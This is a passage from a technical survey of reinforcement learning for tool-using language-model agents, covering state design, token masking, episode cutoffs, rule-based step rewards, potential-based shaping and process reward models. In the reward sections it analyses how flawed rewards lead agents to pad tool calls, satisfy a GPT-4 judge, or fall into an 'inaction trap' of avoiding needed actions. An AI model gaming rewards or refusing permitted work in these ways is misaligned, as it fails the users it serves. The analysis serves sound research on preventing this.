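Li and colleagues tested how much summaries matter by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent solved 49.0% of tasks with the weakest summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the strongest summariser. The 6.5-point gap between the weakest and strongest amounts to 13 tasks in a sample of 200. Its standard error is about 5 points if the runs were independent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.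 The summarisers were also told to suggest plausible next steps, so the strongest may have helped with planning as well as memory. After training with compaction, the agent reached 56.0% with its own summaries, but some of that gain presumably came from ordinary practice at the task.

A designer can also keep the state short from the start. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only its current subtask, the latest observation and a progress note. After each action, the model updates the note using the action and the new observation. The latest observation is also supplied separately in case the note omits something the model needs immediately. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 97% of unseen tasks this way, compared with 77% for the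 best earlier method in the comparison. The result shows that an agent can do these tasks without its full history, but the gain cannot be attributed to the shorter state alone, because the model also learned from expert demonstrations with subtasks and notes written by a stronger model.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

Reasoning text is an obvious candidate for deletion because it takes up much of the context. Some chat templates, which turn a list of messages into the model's input, automatically remove it from earlier turns. The input then contains the model's past calls and their results, but not the reasoning behind the calls.

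Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that keeping earlier reasoning improved the scores of Qwen3 models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard by about 2 to 5 points. The lower end of that range is weak evidence, because changing the random seed alone could move a multi-turn score by about 3 points. Presenting the history as separate messages in the model's native format, rather than as a single user message, raised scores by 6 to 8 points. A state is therefore an exact sequence of tokens, since two sequences with the same information can lead to different behavior.

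*The MiniMax-M2 Series* also recommends keeping all earlier reasoning and reports consistent gains, particularly in search and software engineering, but gives no figures. Both groups changed the state of a finished model and did not compare a model trained with its earlier reasoning to one trained without it. A model trained without it might have learned to write what it needs into its calls or visible replies.

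Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, varied the state during training by using three harnesses on ALFWorld. The most basic one returned only the raw observation after each step. The middle one added a list of the tools that would work in the current situation, and the richest one also gave fuller tool descriptions and named the object the agent was carrying. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model with the richest harness beat a 7-billion-parameter model with the basic one by 14.1 points.

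Adding the information later worked less well than including it from the start. When the larger model trained with the basic harness and was tested with the richest one, it scored 22.5 points lower than when it had the richest one throughout. In a similar experiment with the smaller model and another algorithm, brief further training with the richest harness raised the score from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below a model that had used this harness from the beginning.

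The list of working tools comes from the simulator's hidden state, and real environments rarely provide such a list. The agent could, however, work out which object it is carrying from the full history, so naming the object only saves it that effort. Kim and colleagues did not test this line separately from the fuller tool descriptions, so its own contribution is unknown.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success across more than 25,000 runs. But they compared two harnesses that differed mainly in how the model writes a tool call, and both appended each result to the history. They also did not train any models. Kim and colleagues changed the information in the state, which probably explains most of the difference.

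### Attempt A as training records

Suppose the prompt for the fare task has 150 tokens, each of the model's three steps has 40 and each tool result has 10. Attempt A then produces three records:

| Record | State | Action | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt (150 tokens) | The rate call (40) | 1.10 (10) |
| 2 | The prompt, the rate call and 1.10 (200) | The calculation (40) | 418.88 (10) |
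| 3 | All of the above (250) | The final answer (40) | None; the attempt ends |

Only the action column counts toward the loss. The software multiplies each token's term in the policy gradient by a mask that is 1 for tokens in the record's action and 0 for all others. The rate call is the action in record 1 and part of the state in records 2 and 3, so without the mask, training would count it three times.

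Another reason to mask tool output is that a positive advantage on the tokens of "1.10" would teach the model to write exchange rates itself, as if it were the service. In attempt C, the update would make the model less likely to predict 0.91, which was an accurate reply to the wrong request. *Polar* (2026), a system for training with existing harnesses, also trains only on tokens that the policy sampled. The masked tokens still influence the update, because the model conditions on them when it computes the probability of each action.

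The three records total 720 tokens (190 + 240 + 290) if the trainer processes them separately. But each state begins with the whole previous record, so the trainer can merge them into one sequence of 290 tokens with three unmasked stretches of 40 tokens each. This produces the same update with less compute. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports speedups of up to 40 times from processing shared prefixes only once.

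Merging steps into one sequence works only if each state continues the previous record. When the harness has removed reasoning or compacted the history, the trainer must start a new sequence. In one of He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts fit into a single sequence, and the average attempt needed 2.4 sequences.

This can distort comparisons within a group. If attempt A became three sequences and the others stayed whole, the mean reward over sequences would be 4/6, or about 0.67, whereas the mean over attempts is 0.5. He and colleagues therefore average over attempts, because the number of sequences depends on incidental details of the harness.

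### Retokenisation

A record can also have the right text but the wrong tokens. The model samples tokens, but the harness usually passes messages on as text, and the software converts the whole conversation into tokens again on the next turn. In an example from He and colleagues, the model writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving", but the conversion produces "hav" and "ing". They note that the tokens can also differ because a chat template adds or removes markers between messages, or because the program that reads tool calls alters the text itself by changing the spacing or repairing faulty syntax.

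The trainer then computes probabilities for tokens that the model never sampled. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes this as updating on a trajectory that did not happen. To avoid this, *Miles v0.1* and *ProRL Agent* (2026) both store the sampled tokens, reuse them on later turns, and tokenize only the new text.

*T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) also stored the tokens when training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal. It recorded which of the model's subnetworks had processed each token, too, and used the same ones in training. Together, these steps reduced the gap between sampling and training log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013.

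Storing the original tokens can also cause an error. If the model's next prompt contained a re-encoded version of them, the record pairs its next response with a prompt that did not produce it. He et al. therefore start a new sequence wherever the two versions differ.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measures how often re-encoding unchanged text produces different tokens. On addition and grade-school word problems, this affected up to 5.2% of attempts but never more than 0.08% of tokens. Dong and Qin then split tokens on purpose to see how sensitive training is to such changes. Splitting about one token in 25 moved a single update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch of eight attempts did. The effect was larger for tokens near the start of an attempt.

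The effect on final accuracy is less clear. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of attempts, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs, and its average advantage across all 18 was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The interval includes zero, so even a rate of change far above the natural one may not reduce accuracy on average. These tasks involved no tools, so the experiments do not cover the changes that occur when a tool call is parsed and written out again. When Dong and Qin did this with nine sample calls, the text changed every time. Storing the tokens is still sensible because it removes the error with little overhead, but there is little evidence that it makes models much better.

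### How an attempt ends

In the simplest case, an episode ends when the model gives a final answer. A program scores the answer, and since no further reward can follow, the value after that step is zero.

An error message from a tool is usually an observation. In Kim and colleagues' environment, a malformed call returned "Invalid tool format" and the agent could try again. Ending the attempt there would prevent the model from learning to recover. A crashed server or a lost connection provides no information about the model's choice, so it is best to discard the attempt or repeat the interrupted call. A repeated model call can produce a different response, so He and colleagues keep only the last of several calls with the same prompt.

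Most training software also limits the turns, tokens or time an attempt can use. An attempt that reaches a limit can still earn a reward. Yang and colleagues run the task's tests at that point, just as they do when the agent finishes, so the agent gets credit for work that already passes. There is less to credit in an unfinished fare calculation, because the traveller gets nothing until the model gives its answer.

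Hitting a limit differs from failing because the cutoff may come before the model's choices have had their effect. Suppose the software stops attempt A after its second step, when the calculator has returned 418.88 and only the final answer is missing. The state before the calculation had a value of 2/3. If the software records a failure, the calculation has a return of 0 and an apparent advantage of −2/3, the same as the calculation that left out tax in attempt B. But under the example's assumptions, attempt A was certain to succeed after the calculation, so the true advantage is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3.

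A method with a critic can correct this. At a true ending, the critic's error is $r_T - V(s_T)$, because nothing follows. At a cutoff, the error keeps its usual term $\gamma V(s_{T+1})$, which estimates the return from the rest of the attempt. GRPO has no critic, so it must either count a cut-off attempt as a failure or leave it out of training. If such attempts are left out, a model that is doing badly can avoid the penalty by continuing until it reaches the limit.

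Some systems also stop slow attempts. Yang and colleagues start more attempts than they need and cancel the last ones still running, which probably biases the training data toward short attempts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a compromise in which the trainer takes finished attempts only from a window at the front of the queue, typically 30% of the queue's length. Slow attempts then delay the queue but are still used for training.

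The correction at a cutoff is right when the limit exists only to save computation in training. If users will face the same limit, running out of turns is a real failure and the value after the cutoff is zero. The state should then include the number of turns left. After fetching the right rate, a model with two turns left can use the calculator and then answer, but with one turn left it must do the arithmetic unaided. Unless the harness writes the number of turns left into the context, the text is the same in both cases, even though the model's chance of success differs. Giving the number only to the critic would make the credit more accurate, but the model could not adapt its plan. If the model does receive the number, a tester should check its performance under several turn limits.

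Filling the context can end an episode or be a transition within it, depending on the harness. In ordinary training without compaction, the attempt ends when the context is full, whereas in Li and colleagues' system it continues from a summary, up to three times.

### Testing whether the state is sufficient

A state is good enough for assigning credit if two attempts with the same recorded state have the same prospects. Let $z_t$ be the recorded state and $e_t$ everything outside it, such as files, servers and the turn counter. The condition is

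$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid z_t, e_t] = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid z_t]$$

for every $e_t$ that can occur together with $z_t$. To test it, take attempts that reached the same recorded state by different routes, restore the files and counters of each, and let the model complete each of them many times. With 50 completions per attempt and a success rate near one half, the difference between two attempts has a standard error of 10 points, so only large differences will be visible. With 200 completions, it falls to 5 points.

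Identical full histories are rare after the first few steps, so the test is most useful for shortened states. It also applies to training methods that compare steps from different attempts by matching them on part of the state. *A^2Agent* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to find the relevant code in a repository, reports that the same action followed an average of 3.29 different histories. The model may therefore have had different information at steps that match only on the action. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) raises a similar objection to matching on the environment's current state, because the model's prompt also contains the steps that led there.

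If the prospects differ, the remedy depends on the cause. The harness can add a line about anything it tracks, such as the turns left or a server that is still running. If a summary is suspect, the designer can run the task repeatedly from the summary and from the full history. A lower success rate from the summary suggests that it omitted something useful. Neither the harness nor the model can detect some causes, such as an overload that will make the next call fail. Changing the state won't help with those, so training has to average out their effects over more attempts.

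## Step rewards that a program can check

A program can test a step and the environment's reply against a rule and score the step at once, without waiting for the attempt to end. The usual rules differ in how much a pass tells the trainer about progress on the task. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Check | A step passes if | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | A parser can read the call, and the tool and its arguments exist | The call may fail or use the wrong tool |
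| Successful execution | The tool runs without an error | The tool may have answered the wrong request |
| Reference match | The tool name, argument names and values agree with a known correct call | The check rejects other valid calls |
| Tests passed | The code gives the right results on a set of tests | The tests may miss the faulty case |
| Verified change | The files, database or proof have changed as the task requires | The step may have had side effects elsewhere |

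The first call in attempt C passes the two weakest checks, because its syntax is valid and the service returns a rate, but the attempt does not recover from this call. A call with a misspelled tool name would fail both checks but might do less damage, because the error message would give the model a reason to try again.

Format checks help mainly at the start of training. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) sets a penalty of 0.1 for a turn with an invalid call or a first turn with no call. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct format, and most of the improvement typically came within 30 training steps. After that, nearly every step the model takes passes the check, so it no longer separates good steps from bad ones. Yu and colleagues counted the errors of a model that had learned only from successful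 examples and found that malformed calls accounted for 1.1% of cases, and wrong or missing tools for 12.0%.

### Comparing a call with a reference

If the training data contain a correct call for each step, a program can compare the model's call with it part by part. Qian and colleagues use the score

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

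Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is the overlap between the tool names in the model's step and those in the reference, $r_{\text{param}}$ is the same overlap for argument names, and $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the arguments with the right value. $S_{\max}$ is the sum for a perfect match, so the score runs from −3 to 3, and correct format adds 1. If a step contains several calls, the program pairs them with the reference calls to get the highest score.

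Suppose the exchange-rate tool takes two arguments, the source currency and the target currency. The correct call earns all 4 points (1 + 1 + 2), for a score of +3. Attempt C's call has the right tool and argument names but swaps the two values, so it earns 2 points and scores 0. A call to an invented tool with invented arguments scores −3. The swapped call scores higher than the invented one because it looks more like the reference, although it brings the traveller no closer to an answer.

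Partial credit still helped in training. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% overall when trained with partial credit and 36.7% when trained with credit only for an exact match of all calls. For a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the scores were 53.0% and 51.4%. The smaller model's accuracy on basic calls hardly differed (78.0% and 76.4%). Its largest difference was on requests that none of the tools could serve, where the model correctly made no call 56.4% of the time with partial credit and 12.2% without.

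Qian and colleagues trained on single steps, each with the earlier dialogue from the data set in its prompt. The model therefore never had to continue from its own mistakes. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, compared several rewards on complete multi-turn attempts, giving each method 24 updates. These are average scores, in percent, over three tool-use benchmarks:

| Training reward | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
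|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.6 | 25.9 |
| Final answer only | 17.2 | 26.9 |
| Format and call match, as in *ToolRL* | 17.3 | 26.6 |
| Call match for each turn, plus the final answer | 21.0 | 32.7 |

The last row is MatchTIR, which matches calls much as *ToolRL* does but also rewards the final answer and gives each turn its own advantage. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it suggests that matching calls alone is of little use for multi-turn work.

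In Du and colleagues' version of this reward, the program scores every pair of model call and reference call, then accepts pairs starting with the most similar, using each call only once. A turn's reward is the average score of its calls, with unmatched calls scoring 0. Fetching the same exchange rate three times gets credit only once, so this method avoids the padding problem of a flat bonus for each valid step. *HiDiffTIR* (2026) uses the same three-part comparison, but counts argument names only if the tool name is right.

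Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *ToolVerse*. A turn earns 1 if it includes every reference call with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. A turn that fails also gets no credit for later turns, because they argue that an early mistake often invalidates what follows. They get the reference calls by building tasks backwards. A program samples a sequence of tools in which later calls can use earlier results, fills in the arguments from a database, and runs the calls. A language model then writes a request that this sequence would fulfil.

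Reference matching can also reject good work. After attempt C's first call, the model could have divided by the rate instead of multiplying, which would give 340 ÷ 0.91 × 1.12 = 418.46 dollars, or exactly 418.88 with an unrounded rate. Reference matching would still mark the first call as wrong. Using several references per task, or checking the result, would reduce such errors.

A program that compares tool calls can reject a correct call because it is written differently from an equivalent one. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) converts numbers written as text, removes empty fields and ignores the order of entries before comparing arguments. The paper reports that this eliminated 23.5% of false positives, but the mistake it describes, rejecting an equivalent call, is a false negative.

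### Tests and changes in the environment

For coding, an obvious step reward is the increase in the share of tests that pass, since tests do not depend on how the model reached its result. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) examined 48 software bugs from SWE-bench and found that two-thirds had only one failing test, so the share of tests passed was no more informative than the final reward. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model did not get any failing test to pass in 156 attempts, so the reward was always 0.

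Formal proofs offer finer steps. The proof checker Lean verifies each step and reports how many goals remain. Li and Shi rewarded each drop in that number when training a 4-billion-parameter model on algebra theorems. The model reached a 90% success rate after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 when it received only the final reward. Both versions ended at 100% in the runs that remained stable, so the step reward sped up learning without improving the final result.

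Checking the environment can also expose a call that only appears to succeed. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, a write to a protected file returns success but changes nothing unless the agent has first requested access. The write passes an execution check, but a program that reads the file afterwards will detect that it hasn't changed.

### StepTool

Yu and colleagues combined a check of each call with a judgment of its usefulness. For an attempt with $T$ steps, the StepTool reward is

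$$r_t = \alpha\, c_t + u_t \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = d$$

Here $c_t$ (SuccCalling) is 1 for a successful tool call and 0 otherwise. $u_t$ (Contribution) is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the step helped produce the final answer, and $d$ (IsSolved) is a rating of the final answer as solved, unsure or unsolved. $\alpha$ is the weight on call success, and the method rescales all the rewards to a common range.

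A program computes only part of this reward. Rules check the tool name and arguments, and GPT-4 then reads the tool's reply to decide whether the call succeeded. GPT-4 also assigns the Contribution and IsSolved scores. A judge that follows the Contribution instruction literally could give a high score to a call that makes the final answer wrong. In attempt C, for example, the wrong exchange rate contributed a great deal to the final answer and made it wrong.

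The main experiment used PPO with a critic and GAE to train ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that already had basic tool skills. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, the batch size was 8, and a penalty with an initial weight of 0.3 limited drift from the earlier policy. Yu and colleagues write the PPO loss with a ratio of logarithms, $\log \pi_\theta / \log \pi_{\text{old}}$, which is presumably a misprint. If a token's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the standard ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ rises to 1.10, but the ratio of logarithms falls to 0.57. Maximising the printed formula would make good tokens less likely, so an implementation should use the standard ratio.

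The tests were the three parts of ToolBench, in a version with simulated tool replies, and a smaller benchmark called ToolLens. These are the pass rates, in percent, when the model worked through each task in a single sequence:

| Test | PPO with final reward only | Best baseline | StepTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench I1 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 61.1 |
| ToolBench I2 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 56.6 |
| ToolBench I3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 45.9 |
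| ToolLens | 39.2 | 42.8 | 47.3 |

When the model could instead search a tree of alternative calls, StepTool's lead on I1 shrank from 9.3 to 4.1 points. StepTool may therefore train the model partly to avoid mistakes that a search can also recover from.

Yu and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn. In one test, they set all rewards before the final step to zero. In the other, they kept the step rewards but applied ordinary PPO to partial attempts, each ending at an intermediate step. Both versions did clearly worse than the full method, so the gain did not come from the extra rewards alone.

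GPT-4 also judged the pass rate, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy GPT-4, and the 61.1% is not independent evidence that it completed more tasks. Two results reduce this concern. The PPO baseline also trained on GPT-4's verdicts about final answers, yet it scored no better than the starting model. On I1, StepTool also used 87% of the tools that the benchmark lists as relevant, compared with 81% for the best baseline. Checking the completed tasks by hand or with a program would have settled the question.

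### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding step rewards changes what the model is trying to maximise. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, how to add them without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that gives a number to every state. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the discounted change in the potential:

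$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

In the discounted sum of these rewards, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T-t+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If the potential is zero after the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_t)$ remains. The new action value is therefore $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. The state's value also falls by that amount, so the true advantages don't change either.

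For the fare task, let the potential be 0.5 once the history contains the right exchange rate, and zero before that and after the final answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards are:

| Attempt | Rate call | Calculation | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 1 |
| B | +0.5 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets credit for the right rate immediately and loses the same amount at the end. Fetching the rate again earns nothing, because the potential is already 0.5. If the potential were the true value of each state, the rewards in attempt B would be +1/6, −2/3 and 0, which equal the advantages of its steps.

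A bonus of 0.1 for each successful call has no such protection. Suppose the model has already calculated 418.88 and each further call has a 5% chance of crashing the attempt. Answering now earns 1, but making one more call first earns more on average, 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. If the harness allows 20 more calls, the best policy under this reward makes all 20, and the traveller gets an answer only 36% of the time.

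Potential-based shaping has no effect if a trainer adds up each attempt's rewards and gives the totals to GRPO, because the totals in the table are the same as the original outcome rewards. Shaping can speed up learning only in an algorithm that uses the rewards step by step, such as PPO with a critic, where information about an early step arrives sooner.

Shaping of this kind is sufficient to protect the best policy, but it isn't necessary. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition. For a history $h$, let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{proc}}(h)$ be the set of actions that allow the highest total step reward over the rest of the attempt, and let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set that allows the highest final reward. Every policy that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome if and only if

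$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{proc}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

The condition concerns totals, so individual scores may be wrong as long as the right actions still have the highest totals. A tie for the highest total between a good action and a bad one violates the condition, because the policy could then choose the bad one. The bonus example also violates it, because making another call has the highest step reward even though answering is most likely to succeed.

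Wu and colleagues tested the condition on small tasks in which a model pays for noisy clues about a hidden answer. The best policy for these tasks can be calculated exactly. Models trained on the final reward came close to that policy, while models trained on the immediate gain from each clue behaved more like a rule that looks only one clue ahead. The researchers also tried crediting each clue with later gains, gradually raising the discount factor from 0 to 1. Violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and the learned choices moved toward the best policy over the same range.

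A designer can't check every history in a real task, but can look for violations in a sample. To do this, the designer finds states where two actions lead to clearly different success rates, then compares the total step rewards that follow each action. The results depend on how the current model continues the task, so the designer should repeat the comparison as the model improves.

### Customer service and Iterative Reward Calibration

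Reasonable-looking rewards can make a model worse. Modecrua and colleagues trained airline agents on Tau-Bench, a benchmark in which another model plays the customer and a program compares the final database with the correct one. They tested the agents on 50 different tasks, with four attempts at each. Their first version rewarded each turn according to its type:

| Type of turn | First reward | Calibrated reward |
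|---|---|---|
| Call that matches a reference exactly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Lookup that changes nothing | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other call that changes the database | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Call that returns an error | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The first rewards hurt both of the models they trained. These are the pass rates, in percent:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
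|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| Final reward only | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| First turn rewards | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 66.7 | 69.5 |

The larger model scored 14 points lower with the first set of turn rewards than with the final reward alone. One cause was that the method adds two advantages for each turn, one from comparing the turn's reward across attempts and one from comparing final outcomes. Lookups had an average turn advantage of only +0.05, and adding the outcome advantage brought their total to −0.65. Training therefore discouraged lookups, even though the designers had meant to encourage them and an agent needs them to find a customer's booking.

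The turn rewards also spread the update over the wrong steps. With the final reward alone, turns that at least partly matched a reference call received 86.4% of the training signal. With the first turn rewards, they received 47.5%, and lookups and other calls that change the database received another 26.5%.

Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 30% of the 14-point gap to these two problems and the other 70% to the learning rate, which was a third as high in the run with turn rewards. They did not repeat that run at the higher rate, so this split is an estimate. If it is right, the turn rewards account for about 4 points of the gap.

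Their remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, works as follows:

1. Choose an initial reward for each type of turn.
2. Let the current model make a batch of attempts, and record which ones succeed.
3. Compare every turn with the reference calls and assign it a type.
4. For each type, calculate the correlation between its presence in an attempt and the attempt's success.
5. Make the type's reward proportional to this correlation, or zero if the correlation is too weak.
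6. Calculate the advantages that training would use, and check that their average has the intended sign for each type.
7. Repeat until all the signs are right and an attempt's average turn reward correlates well enough with success. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

In the fare task, fetching the right rate correlates with success at 0.58 over the four attempts, so it earns a positive reward. Using the calculator occurs in every attempt, so it gets zero even if the task requires it. Lookups in the airline task also got zero, because they were about equally common in successful and failed attempts.

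Modecrua and colleagues did not follow step 5 literally. Calls with errors were far more common in failed attempts, and calls that changed the database were only slightly more common, but both ended up with a reward of −0.1. The correlations also combine tasks of different difficulty. If hard tasks cause both errors and failures, errors will look more harmful than they are. Calculating the correlation separately for each task would avoid this.

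Calibration repaired the damage, but the experiment doesn't show that turn rewards beat the final reward. With the larger model, the calibrated version led by 1.5 points, or 3 attempts out of 200. The standard error of that difference is nearly 5 points, even if all the attempts are independent.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

Step rewards are most clearly useful when the final reward provides no information. GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group of attempts. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, each reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. With $G$ independent attempts and a success probability $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. This is 12.5% for four attempts at the fare task, with $p = 1/2$, and 85% for eight attempts at a task that the model solves 2% of the time.

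The same thing can happen at a single turn when the trainer compares turns across attempts. Zhou and colleagues set the advantage to zero if every attempt has the same reward at that turn.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others, but the extra attempts take a lot of compute. On a set of file-editing tasks, Li and Shi found that the model learned nothing from 65% of GRPO's updates because every attempt had failed. DAPO reduced this share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many attempts as it used. Rewarding steps that a program could check reduced it to 8% without extra attempts.

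Li and Shi explain the effect with a formula for variance. Let $O$ be an attempt's outcome reward, $P$ the total of its step rewards and $\beta$ their weight, so that the full reward is $R = O + \beta P$. Within a group,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, P)$$

If every attempt fails, $O$ is constant, so the first and last terms are zero. The model can then learn only if the attempts differ in $P$. Strict potential-based shaping can't help, because it adds the same total to every attempt that starts from the same state. The rewards for progress in Li and Shi's proofs help because a failed attempt keeps them, but for the same reason they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

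### Penalties and the inaction trap

Some mistakes are easy to detect, even though progress is often hard to verify. Suppose all four attempts to work out the fare fail, and one does the calculation before fetching an exchange rate. A program can detect this mistake from the order of the calls. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewards are −0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is −0.125. Subtracting the mean gives the penalised attempt an advantage of −0.375 and the other three an advantage of +0.125 each.

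This gives the model something to learn from, but it also encourages every step of three failed attempts. Li and Shi therefore apply the penalty only to the tokens of the offending action, and normalise it separately from the outcome reward. In one comparison, the model needed twice as many attempts to reach a set success rate when the rule rewards were added to the attempt's total instead.

One test of penalties used TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in a container. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, violations averaged 3.71 per episode with the final reward alone and 0.66 with the penalty. The agent also took more useful actions with the penalty, about 13 per episode compared with 4, so it was not avoiding violations simply by doing less.

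The model completed 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that a penalty can greatly reduce harmful commands. But because the model completed so few tasks with either reward, the experiment provides little evidence of how much a penalty would hurt the performance of a capable agent, for which a forbidden shortcut might often be the quickest way to finish.

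Penalizing errors can teach a model to do nothing if no reward is given for the task itself. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model on theorem proving with only a penalty for proof steps that caused errors. In all three runs, its success rate fell to almost zero. They call this the inaction trap: a model that attempts nothing makes no errors, so doing nothing is the best policy under such a reward. Adding a reward for progress prevented the collapse in only one of three runs.

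The trap can also appear when the rules have little to do with success. On the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, Li and Shi tried general rules such as confirming before a call. The agent soon learned to avoid risky calls, including those the customer needed. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but on average they worked no better than the final reward alone. A program could use them to detect a forbidden change to a booking, but not to determine which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

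Li and Shi recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and penalising only specific actions, not a lack of progress. They also pair each penalty with a reward for the correct alternative, such as fetching a rate before calculating. The small penalty for a first turn without a tool call, mentioned earlier, goes against their advice not to penalise inaction. It is probably harmless, because an invalid call receives the same penalty and a valid call avoids both.

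A reward for the correct alternative works only if the model sometimes tries it. In the protected-file task, the untrained model never read the file that explained how to request access, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, but one demonstration of the right sequence was enough for the model to learn the task. A designer can check for this problem before training by sampling a few groups of attempts and measuring the variance of the proposed step reward within each group. If the variance is zero in nearly every group, the model needs demonstrations or easier tasks before it can learn from the reward.

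## Step rewards from a trained or judging model

A program can compare a tool call with a reference, but it can't judge whether a search query was sensible or whether one line of an argument follows from the last. Designers score such steps with another model, which may be a general language model with grading instructions, usually called a judge, or a model trained to score steps, called a process reward model (PRM). Researchers use the term "step reward" for at least three different quantities, and a model that predicts one of them well may predict the others badly.

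### Correctness, value and progress

A score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the attempt is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The likelihood of success is the action value $Q(s,a)$ and the change is the advantage $A(s,a)$, which work on PRMs often calls progress. In the fare task, the three often disagree:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
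|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the right rate (A, B, D) | Yes | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| Fetching the right rate again | Yes, but redundant | 2/3 | 0 |
| Calculation without tax (B) | No | 0 | −2/3 |
| Final answer of 374.00 (B) | Copies the calculator correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong-direction rate call (C) | No | 0 | −1/2 |
| Calculation with that rate (C) | Sound arithmetic, wrong input | 0 | 0 |

Progress comes closest to what the policy gradient needs. A reward equal to the chance of success rewards the model for being in a good position, so a model that fetches the right rate twice receives 2/3 both times, even though the second fetch makes no progress. Correctness has the advantage of not depending on which model finishes the task. The chance of success after a step changes as the model improves, so a PRM that predicts it gradually goes out of date.

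### Labels from people

The earliest PRMs for language models learned from human labels on mathematical solutions. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared such labels with final-answer feedback. According to the summary in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025), final-answer feedback gave similar accuracy at lower cost but led to less sound reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, and trained a PRM to score correct steps above incorrect and irrelevant ones.

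Tool use is harder to label, because a sensible step may achieve nothing. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at question answering, web research, function calling and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Opening a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, so the labels don't penalize exploration.

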